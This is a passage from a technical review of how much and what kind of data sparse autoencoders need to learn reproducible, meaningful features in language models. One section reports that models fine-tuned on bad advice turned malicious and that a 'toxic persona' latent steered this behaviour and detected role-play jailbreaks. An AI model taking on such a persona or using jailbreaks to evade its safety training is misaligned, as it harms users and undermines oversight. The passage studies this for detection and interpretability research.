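where ℓ is the loss on one activation and L is the average loss on new activations from that source. In a single pass, then, the training loss, measured before each update, is also a fair estimate of the loss on new data. An SAE gains nothing from storing the details of one activation if that activation never comes back. On a second pass the weights already depend on xₜ, so the training loss can fall below L.

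The usual way to repair dead latents, used by Bricken and colleagues, is to periodically reset each latent that has stopped firing so that it points along a single activation, preferably one that the SAE reconstructs badly. In a run over billions of activations, a reset latent stays active only if its direction also helps reconstruct others. When training makes many passes over a small pool, the same activation keeps recurring, so the latent can stay active by reconstructing that one example.

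The guarantee is weaker for real text, because new activations may come from a document that the SAE has already partly trained on, or from a near copy of it. It also covers only text from the same source. A single pass is useful only if the dataset is large. In the 100-prompt example, one pass would not fill a normal batch, so the SAE would hardly memorise or learn anything.

Training an SAE on several passes over a very large set of activations may do little harm, because each activation is a tiny part of what the SAE must fit. Gao and colleagues, for example, reused billions of tokens for their baseline SAEs.

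### What a web corpus can miss

Even a very large dictionary can be incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. The reconstruction may represent the missing boroughs by combining broader latents, just as it could represent New York City with "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". A researcher looking for a single latent to monitor or alter would still not find one.

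More text of the same kind may not solve this. If the 1/N rule extends down to a dictionary of 16,384 latents, only concepts that appear more than about once in 16,000 tokens are likely to get their own latent. A concept that common already appears about 250,000 times in 4 billion tokens. To capture a rarer concept, researchers can widen the dictionary or change the mixture of texts. If a disease is a hundred times as common in medical text as on the web, training on medical text should help about as much as a dictionary a hundred times as wide. This is a rough extrapolation, but it would explain why the medical SAEs in the previous section found so many medical latents with only 50 million tokens.

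The problem is more serious for behaviour that hardly appears in web text, such as a chat model's own refusal of a request. Developers train chat models further after they have learned from general text, and this can change how the models respond to requests. A later section covers a case in which the text used to train an SAE made a large difference to whether it could represent refusal.

Wang and colleagues took this risk knowingly. They trained their SAE on the original GPT-4o model and its pre-training documents because they hypothesized that the important representations form during pre-training. They then applied it to versions of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on bad advice in areas such as health and car maintenance. These versions had begun to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

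To find the relevant latents, they compared average activations on only 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, which narrowed 2.1 million latents to 1,000 candidates. They then added each candidate's decoder direction to the model's activations and kept the ten that changed its behaviour most. Increasing one latent, which they call "toxic persona", made the original model give malicious answers, and decreasing it reduced such answers in the fine-tuned models.

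The same latent also worked on prompts that had not been used to select it. The researchers collected 15,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, and 15,000 ordinary instructions. The latent detected jailbreaks that ask the model to play a rule-breaking character, with a ROC AUC of 0.96 against ordinary instructions and 0.93 against other jailbreaks. So a dictionary trained on general documents can contain a latent that matters for behaviour induced much later, and a few dozen well-chosen prompts can be enough to find it.

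## The case that more data does not settle whether features are real

A held-out test can show that a dictionary works on new prompts, but many different dictionaries may pass the same test. If two of them contain different latents and reconstruct new activations equally well, another billion activations from the same source would not help choose between them. Sceptics about SAEs therefore ask for a null comparison at every data size. Before concluding that a latent represents something in the model, researchers should check that a random dictionary or a random network would not have scored as well.

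*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts this argument in statistical terms. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper treats an explanation e as a simplified model that has to answer questions about a network. The risk of e is

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where q is a question drawn from a chosen set and D measures the error. The task is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest risk. More data give a better estimate of each candidate's risk, but they can't break a tie.

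Suppose a tiny network has an input X that is 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. "The network uses only A" and "the network uses only B" both predict every output correctly, so testing more inputs cannot distinguish them. A researcher can distinguish them by setting A to 1 while X is 0. The output becomes 1, which the second explanation fails to predict. For SAEs, possible sources of evidence beyond more data include second training runs, random baselines and artificial data with known features.

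### Different starting weights, different latents

Paulo and Belrose provide the most direct evidence that many dictionaries fit equally well. In their largest test, on Llama 3 8B, two SAEs trained on the same model and data, with about 131,000 latents each, shared only 30% of them. When they trained nine SAEs on the smaller Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell more slowly as they added SAEs, which suggests that some latents would remain unique however many they trained, though nine is a small number to extrapolate from.

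The share of common latents fell when Paulo and Belrose used wider dictionaries or let more latents fire at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, at similar sparsity, ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) each had a larger share of common latents than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had found more than 90% in common. The 30% figure comes from one wide TopK dictionary, so it would be wrong to quote it as a property of SAEs in general.

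Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. However, a less worrying reason a latent can fail to recur is that two dictionaries can span the same space with different directions. Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none match at the usual threshold of 0.7.

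In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the seed dependence is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and, for each latent, counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a close match. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, but most latents recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the dictionaries were much narrower and the matching used only decoder directions.

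The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments or punctuation. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. To compare their effects, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which roughly compensated for the difference in firing rates. Removing the unstable latents still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

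The geometric evidence is weaker. The unstable directions from one run span much the same space as those from another, but that space is large. Its effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the directions spread over, is 59–65% of the 768 available, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. Two sets of directions that each spread over more than half of the available dimensions would overlap a good deal even if they were unrelated. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked about as well in another, which is better evidence that the directions have something in common.

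Gerasimov and colleagues also used the repeated runs to build a better dictionary. They pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to recur, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Researchers can therefore select for latents that recur without losing much reconstruction accuracy. Recurrence doesn't show that the selected latents are the model's own units, since every run could share the same bias.

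### The most important latents can be the least reproducible

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the latents most important to a model were less likely to recur in another run than latents chosen at random. They measured a latent's importance by how much the model's predictions got worse when they set the latent to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

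This happens because some tokens produce extremely large activation values in a few coordinates, which puts most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and about 99.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B. An SAE must reconstruct this direction well to get a good score, and TopK allows many ways of doing so.

Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and the activation is (10, 0, 0). One latent along PC1 reconstructs it at strength 10. Two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each at strength 10, also reconstruct it, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87), each of which has a similarity of only 0.25 with either latent in the first pair. These codes are equally good under TopK if they fit within the limit on active latents. Removing one latent from a pair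 distorts the reconstruction badly, since it leaves 8.7 units in a direction where the activation had nothing.

Delisle and Tan checked this account by removing only the part of each important latent that lies outside PC1. In four models, that alone reproduced 88–100% of the damage. They also added an L1 penalty to TopK training. In the example, the two-latent code has a total strength of 20 and the single latent only 10, so the penalty favours the single latent. On GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. The share was also 95–100% for ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty in all eight models tested, so the penalty explains at least part of their greater stability.

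PC1 also distorts explained variance. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

1 − EV = w(1 − EV on PC1) + (1 − w)(1 − EV outside PC1)

The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the second term has a weight of about 0.0011. An SAE that leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained therefore adds only about 0.0004 to the total unexplained fraction, and its reported EV is 99.96%. Testing on more held-out prompts would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal how much variance the SAE misses outside PC1.

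Delisle and Tan propose two corrections. The first subtracts the PC1 component from each activation, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the component back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% and improved reconstruction outside PC1. The second, which needs no retraining, leaves latents that point partly along PC1 out of the ranking. This excludes at most 4% of the dictionary and gives recurrence of 77.5–96%.

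The corrected rankings were also somewhat more useful. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five latents from the top 50. With the original ranking, they never succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen. Excluding the PC1 latents raised the success rates to 9%, 32% and 4%.

The problem is not universal. In the two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents recurred without any correction. Many released dictionaries also avoid most of the distortion in EV because their developers normalised the activations or removed the extreme ones. However, the corrections do not remove seed dependence across whole dictionaries, where the share of latents with a match stayed between 44% and 68%. Delisle and Tan trained on only 5 million activations, drawing each about 16 times on average, so a larger dataset might raise that share.

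Their result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents matter more, because the latents that rebuild PC1 make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence. But researchers usually study the top of a ranking, where the exception occurs.

### Dictionaries with random parts

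Recurrence doesn't show that training found anything meaningful, and a test can reward a dictionary for reasons that have little to do with what it learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values. They trained on 500 million tokens of web text and used 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B. Each ordinary SAE had three restricted counterparts:

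- Frozen decoder: the directions that latents add to the reconstruction stay random, and the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that latents detect stay random, while the decoder and the firing thresholds learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent; guessing would score 0.5. Editing is the score on the Paris-and-Japan test from SAEBench.

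| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests and don't claim that SAEs have failed.

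No single restricted SAE nearly matches full training on every measure. The soft-frozen SAE nearly matches it on interpretation and editing, while the frozen-decoder SAE comes closest on probing but does badly on editing. Across all models and settings, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs perform equally well.

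The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. Each latent's direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, r. This allows the direction 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r, so the latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, compared with a few hundredths by chance. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.681, and the probing score to 0.637.

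The frozen encoder is a better baseline than the frozen decoder for interpretation and probing, because both tests depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder controls. On probing, the frozen encoder scored 0.138 above guessing, about 62% of the trained SAE's margin of 0.221. On interpretation, about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Training clearly helps, but with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some random detectors will match a concept by luck.

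The editing results are less informative than they look, because the score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, failing completely on the first measure and succeeding completely on the second. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. The random baselines scored nearly the same there, probably because neither they nor the trained SAEs can edit those layers.

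Korznikov and colleagues also found that one SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. By the end of training, explained variance had risen only to 0.86. If this is common, an SAE can learn to reconstruct well long before it settles on particular directions, which would help explain why Ghosh and colleagues got good reconstruction but few matching latents from small samples.

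### Tests on data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so it is hard to tell whether dictionaries that score well on a benchmark have found them. Researchers can check this on artificial activations built from features they chose. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

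When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. Whether a dictionary is right can therefore depend on the SAE's design, even when the data come from the same source. It is doubtful that TopK's advantage carries over to language models, where its random baselines also came close to the trained SAE.

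Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the benchmarks themselves on artificial data with known features. There were 16,384 features, some common and some rare, and certain features could fire only if a broader one did. He trained 35 SAEs of five types and added four controls: two with random weights, one with shuffled decoder directions, and a perfect dictionary that used the true features. He measured how well each benchmark's ranking agreed with the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones.

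Sparse probing is the same kind of test as the one in the table above, using one or more latents. The other two tests remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as one between profession and gender, and checks whether removing the gender latents corrects it. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether removing the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class. The table gives rank correlations with the truth, where 1 is perfect agreement.

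| Benchmark | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its standard setting of 10 latents, TPP had no relation to the ground truth. Its scores matched the ground truth better for rare features, which the SAEs were too small to cover, than for the features the SAEs should have learned. SCR looks acceptable at 10 latents, except that it scored the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores at 500 latents fell as training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

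Probing did better, but it distinguished poorly between good SAEs and very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every SAE had accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing also doesn't use the decoder, so shuffling the decoder cannot change the score. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretation or editing in this way, because artificial features have no descriptions in words and there is no language model to edit. Two of the four tests that Korznikov and colleagues questioned therefore still haven't been checked against known features.

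Chanin also ran each benchmark five times on one unchanged SAE, using different random seeds. For probing with a single latent, he calculated that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder above was 0.029. Those two scores were averages over three training runs, so the threshold doesn't apply directly, but it shows that this version of the test gives little evidence about gaps of that size. In a newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5, the threshold is only 0.004.

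### Choosing a null comparison

Larger samples make some weak tests easier to pass, such as doing better than guessing. Suppose a classifier predicts whether text is positive or negative from a model's activations with 70% accuracy. That is 4 standard errors above guessing on 100 test prompts and 40 on 10,000. If a classifier also gets 70% using activations from a network with random weights, the extra prompts only make it more certain that the text contains information about sentiment, and they provide no evidence about what the model learned.

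*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole analysis again on B randomised networks. If T is the score on the real network, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. In one experiment, the paper compares BERT, a language model from 2018, with 100 randomised copies. Classifiers on every layer of the real model predicted the sentiment of film reviews well above chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the vectors for individual tokens and remains after random processing.

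Comparing a trained model with random layers can also support a claim about what the model learned. A regression on Pythia 160M could partly predict the location of a place from its name, with an R² of about 0.45 before any transformer layer had run. Passing the same token vectors through random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did much better than the random ones, so training had added to the geographic information already in the token vectors.

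For SAEs, comparisons with a random network and with a random dictionary test different claims. If a latent looks just as good in a dictionary trained on a randomised network, the finding may reflect the text or the architecture more than what the model learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable latents in such networks. If the latent looks just as good in a dictionary with a frozen encoder, the finding may reflect the search through many latents more than SAE training. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their restricted SAEs on the same data as the real one and reporting the gap for each test separately.

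The comparison has to include the search that produced the finding. For the "toxic persona" latent that Wang and colleagues found, a suitable baseline would repeat their whole search with random encoder directions and check whether the latent it selected detected jailbreaks equally well. Their test on new prompts makes a chance result unlikely, but it can't show whether the trained dictionary was necessary.

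Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each SAE on one graphics card, so training 20 null dictionaries would take ten days. For an SAE trained on ten prompts, all 20 would take a minute or two, so there is little reason to leave them out.

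## Does a dictionary memorise a small activation set?

An SAE trained on 100 short prompts can have more latents than training activations, so it could give each activation its own latent. Such a dictionary would score perfectly on its training prompts, even if it did badly on others. It is easy to construct one by hand, but harder to tell whether training produces one.

### A dictionary that stores its data

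Take m training activations and subtract their average from each, which gives x₁, …, xₘ. Assume that none of these is zero and that no two point in the same direction. The SAE has at least m latents and uses TopK with k = 1. Set both the encoder and the decoder direction of latent i to

dᵢ = xᵢ / ‖xᵢ‖

and set any spare latents to zero. When the SAE receives a training activation xⱼ, latent i has the strength

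dᵢ·xⱼ = ‖xⱼ‖ cos(dᵢ, xⱼ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖xⱼ‖, with equality only if dᵢ and xⱼ point in the same direction. Only dⱼ does, so TopK keeps latent j, and the reconstruction is ‖xⱼ‖dⱼ = xⱼ. The SAE therefore reconstructs every training activation with zero error, using one active latent for each. Activations that share a direction can share a latent, so the SAE needs only as many latents as there are distinct directions.

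On a new activation x, TopK picks the stored direction d with the highest cosine s. If s is positive, the reconstruction is (d·x)d and the error is

‖x − (d·x)d‖² = ‖x‖²(1 − s²)

Suppose the stored activations are (3, 4) and (4, −3), so the latents point along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). A new activation (0, 5) gives strengths of 4 and −3. The SAE keeps only the first latent and outputs (2.4, 3.2), with a squared error of 9 out of 25, or 36%. The cosine between the new activation and the first stored one is 0.8. If every new activation were this close to a stored one, EV would be 100% on the training prompts and about 64% on new ones.

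An L1 penalty doesn't discourage memorisation. When dictionary directions have length 1, the strengths in any exact reconstruction of x must sum to at least ‖x‖, and the memorising dictionary reaches that minimum. A larger k doesn't prevent memorisation either, at least if all activations have length 1. If latent i has strength ReLU(dᵢ·x − τ)/(1 − τ), with the threshold τ above the largest cosine between any two stored directions, its strength is 1 on xᵢ and 0 on every other training activation. Only one latent then fires on each training activation, even if k = 32. This version does worse on new data. With τ = 0.9, a new activation whose cosine with the closest stored direction is 0.8 activates no latents.

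If each prompt has 20 tokens, a dictionary's 16,384 latents outnumber the activations from up to 819 prompts. If the prompts also share a template with eight fixed opening tokens, the dictionary can store every distinct activation from up to 1,364 prompts.

A memorising dictionary does worse on new prompts the further their activations are from the stored ones. If activations were spread evenly over all directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space, the best of 2,000 stored directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07 with a new activation, and the dictionary would lose more than 99% of it. Real activations are far more alike. A researcher can measure how well a memorising dictionary would do, without training anything, by finding the nearest training activation for each held-out one. The resulting EV is a useful baseline, since a trained SAE that doesn't exceed it reconstructs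 new prompts no better than storing the training data would.

This comparison can mislead in models where a few extreme values produce most of the variance. In the most extreme case Delisle and Tan found, 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction. A dictionary that reconstructed only that direction on new prompts would still have a generalisation gap of at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Whether training gets there

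The memorising dictionary has the lowest possible reconstruction error, but gradient descent starts from random directions and may not reach it. A direction that many activations share affects the error on all of them, so learning it reduces the total error more than fitting one example does. An SAE allowed 32 latents per token can also combine shared directions instead of storing whole activations. A latent that never fires gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so some latents may never learn to store an example. Resetting dead latents makes memorisation more likely, because each reset latent starts out as a stored example.

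There is a proof for a close relative of the SAE. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, study a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to recover an input from a noisy copy. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rely on the same task. Their network computes

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ᵀx)

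so the columns of W₁ and W₂ correspond to the encoder and decoder directions of an SAE. During training, they add noise with standard deviation σ to each input and apply weight decay, a penalty on large weights, with strength λ. They prove that the loss has a local minimum where, apart from a small correction, the first m columns of both matrices are rᵢxᵢ and the rest are zero, with

rᵢ = √[ (‖xᵢ‖² − mλ) / (‖xᵢ‖⁴ + σ²‖xᵢ‖²) ]

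As σ and λ approach zero, rᵢ approaches 1/‖xᵢ‖, which gives the memorising dictionary above. With σ = 0.2 and inputs of length 1, rᵢ is still about 0.98.

The proof assumes at least as many hidden units as samples, weight decay weak enough that mλ is below the smallest squared length, and a negative inner product between every pair of samples. At most 2,305 vectors in 2,304 dimensions can meet this last condition, and activations from similar prompts almost certainly don't. Zhang and colleagues say that the condition mainly simplifies the proof and that similar conclusions hold more generally. They also note that the loss has many other local minima, so the theorem doesn't show that training finds this one.

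Experiments on photographs of faces suggest that a dictionary can memorise a small training set. When the network was trained on five photographs, its learned columns were recognisable copies of them. When it was trained on 10,000, the columns captured general patterns of variation instead. Unlike that network, an SAE has a sparsity limit and no noise to remove, so the number of examples it needs to stop memorising could be quite different.

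Zhang and colleagues also prove that if some samples are exact duplicates and the others form well-sampled clusters, there is a local minimum where a single network stores the duplicated samples and learns the general structure of the rest. This may matter for prompts made from a template, because an SAE could reduce its loss a good deal by storing the activations of the fixed opening tokens.

Zhang and colleagues can detect memorised samples in image models because these samples activate a few units very strongly. This test is of little use for SAEs, where inputs normally activate a few latents strongly. A more direct check would be to compare each decoder direction with every training activation and look for latents that nearly match one activation and fire on almost nothing else. Finding no such latents would not rule out overfitting, since the dictionary could also overfit through small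 adjustments to many latents, none of which resembles a training activation.

### From stored examples to features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) show how a network can move from storing examples to learning features as its dataset grows. They trained a small network to compress each artificial input into two numbers and then reconstruct it. The inputs were made of 10,000 features, each present with probability 0.001.

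With few training examples, the two-number codes of the examples formed a regular polygon, one corner per example, while the directions for the features had no clear shape. With many examples, the directions for five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other features. Between these extremes, adding examples first raised the error on new data and then lowered it, a pattern known as double descent.

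Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, found that the transition to general features moved when he changed how often features occurred, but not when he changed the weight decay. Networks began to learn general features once the dataset contained each one roughly ten times. The pattern was less clean with more than two hidden dimensions. When one example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000 examples, the network represented that example and four general features, instead of five general features.

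If ten occurrences were also enough for an SAE, a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would need about 100,000 activations. But the experiment is only a rough guide to SAEs, because Henighan and colleagues forced many features through a narrow layer, while an SAE's layer is much wider than its input and has plenty of room to store examples. In Jermyn's experiment, the transition to general features also came at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and neither he nor the original team could explain the difference.

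### What the theory guarantees

Statisticians have long studied how many samples a dictionary needs before its error on new data must be close to its training error. In *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010) note that when a dictionary can be as large as its sample, the obvious algorithm is to memorise the sample, but they expect the resulting dictionary to perform poorly on new signals. Their bounds limit how far the error on new signals can exceed the training error.

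Let activations have n dimensions and length 1, and let the dictionary D have p directions, also of length 1. For an activation x, the error is

h(x) = the smallest ‖x − Da‖ over all codes a whose absolute strengths sum to at most λ

If the m training activations are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

E[h] ≤ (average h on the training set) + √[ np ln(4λ√m) / 2m ] + √(t / 2m) + √(4 / m)

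for every dictionary at once. The second term on the right is by far the largest for an SAE. It depends on np, the number of entries in the dictionary, and shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√m.

Consider Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with activations of 4,096 numbers, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Here np is about 67 million. Let λ be 32, and simplify the main term by setting its constants to 1:

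√[ np ln(λm) / m ]

The error h is at most 1, because the code can be all zeros. The bound is therefore uninformative until this term is below 1, which takes about 1.7 billion activations. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 200 billion. With the theorem's constants, getting below 1 takes about 500 million, still more than many SAEs are trained on.

Vainsencher and colleagues prove a similar bound for codes with at most k active latents, but only if the dictionary is nearly orthogonal. For every latent, the absolute cosines with its k − 1 most similar latents must sum to less than 1. With k = 32, even 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions fail this condition, since the sum is typically about 1.6. *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013) requires only that no combination of k latents comes too close to cancelling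 out. It also covers activations of different lengths. Its bound shrinks with sample size m at the same rate, √(log m / m), and still grows with the number of entries in the dictionary.

All these bounds assume that each activation gets its best code. An SAE has to compute its code with one matrix multiplication and a simple rule, so its encoder could generalise worse than its dictionary.

The numbers are so large partly because the guarantee covers every possible dictionary, including ones that training would never reach, and every distribution of activations, including one spread evenly in all directions. The memorising dictionary has no training error and can fail almost completely on new data, so no guarantee this general can be useful when there are fewer activations than latents. But the range between 16,384 and 1.7 billion activations is wide, and researchers have to train ordinary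 SAEs to find out where they start to generalise.

### Replaying stored activations

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) ran the most systematic version of this experiment in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. The 1.28 billion activations for one of their larger runs on Llama 3.1 8B take up 9.5 tebibytes of storage, so they wanted to know whether an SAE could train repeatedly on a smaller set.

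They trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents on layer 15 activations from web text. The dictionaries had about 16k, 32k, 64k or 128k latents, and the training budgets were 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion presentations. Each use of an activation counts as one presentation, including repeats. For each combination, they varied the number of unique activations in eight steps, from using every activation once to making 128 passes over a buffer containing 1/128 of the budget. This gave 96 runs, which they compared by EV on a million held-out tokens.

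When trained on a total of 128 million activations, the 16k dictionary had a held-out EV of 0.639 if all of them were different, but 0.580 if training made 128 passes over the same 1 million. Heavy replay also removed most of the benefit of a wider dictionary. Going from 16k to 64k latents raised EV by 0.026 with fresh data, but by only 0.006 with 1 million unique activations.

Increasing the buffer size helped a lot at first and then hardly at all. Koriagin and colleagues count a buffer as sufficient if its EV is within 0.005 of the best run's EV for the same budget and dictionary. The table shows the smallest sufficient buffer they tried.

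| Latents | Budget of 128 million | Budget of 640 million | Budget of 1.28 billion | Best EV at 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 8 million | 20 million | 20 million | 0.653 |
| 32k | 16 million | 40 million | 40 million | 0.681 |
| 64k | 16 million | 80 million | 80 million | 0.703 |
| 128k | 16 million | 80 million | 160 million | 0.720 |

At the largest budget, a buffer of about 1,200 unique activations per latent is enough at every width. The 16k dictionary is trained for 64 passes over 20 million activations with almost no loss, and the 128k dictionary for eight passes over 160 million. The 16k dictionary's 20 million activations are about an eightieth of what the simplified bound required.

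The figure of 1,200 activations per latent is less exact than its constancy suggests. Each buffer was twice as large as the one before, so the true threshold could be anywhere between about 600 and 1,200. It also depends on the tolerance, since allowing a loss of only 0.0025 at the 640-million budget doubled the sufficient buffer for three of the four widths. The figure does not hold at the smallest budget, where the 128k dictionary needed only about 120 activations per latent because it was too undertrained to benefit much from more variety.

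A ratio of 1,200 also doesn't mean a latent needs 1,200 examples of its feature. Because 32 of the 16,384 latents are active on each activation, 20 million activations give the average latent about 39,000 different examples. That is far more than Jermyn's ten, but the two numbers measure different things. Common latents raise the average, while the last gains in EV may come from latents that fire much less often.

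Koriagin and colleagues found the same levelling off at two other layers of Llama, in three sizes of Qwen3 (a family of open models from Alibaba), and with two other types of SAE. Narrower text did not reduce the number of activations needed. With a 32k dictionary and the 640-million budget, Python code needed 40 million activations, the same as web text, and mathematical text needed 80 million. Mathematical text missed the tolerance at 40 million by only 0.0015, so the difference is not good evidence that it needs more than web text. But the results are evidence against the idea that restricting the subject automatically makes a small pool sufficient, at least for a dictionary of fixed width.

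### A formula for repeated data

The 96 results fit a formula that treats replay as a discounted form of new data. Let U be the number of unique activations and N the number of presentations. The number of repeats is R = N/U − 1, and the effective number of activations is

N_eff = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. When R is much smaller than R*, repeated activations are nearly as useful as new ones. When R is much larger, N_eff levels off at U(1 + R*). With P for the number of latents, the fitted formulas are

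R* = 103.3 P^(−0.526)

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 P^(−0.486) − 0.440 N_eff^(−0.477)

The parameters reproduce the measured values if P is expressed in thousands and the activation counts in millions. The second term in the formula for EV is the loss from having too few latents, and the third term is the loss from having too little effective data.

For the 16k dictionary trained with 128 passes over 1 million activations, P = 16, U = 1 and R = 127. This gives R* ≈ 24.0 and N_eff ≈ 24.9, so 128 passes over the million stored activations are equivalent to one pass over about 25 million fresh ones. The two losses are 0.085 and 0.095, and the predicted EV is 0.580, which matches the measurement. With 128 million fresh activations, the formula predicts an EV of 0.631, about 0.008 below the measured value.

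Wider dictionaries benefit less from replay. For 128k latents, R* is about 8, so no amount of repetition makes a buffer worth more than about nine times its size in fresh data. Koriagin and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the smallest and largest budgets and predicting the middle one, with a typical error of 0.003. A fit to the three narrower dictionaries also predicted the 128k dictionary's results well at the largest budget, but less well when the 128k dictionary was undertrained.

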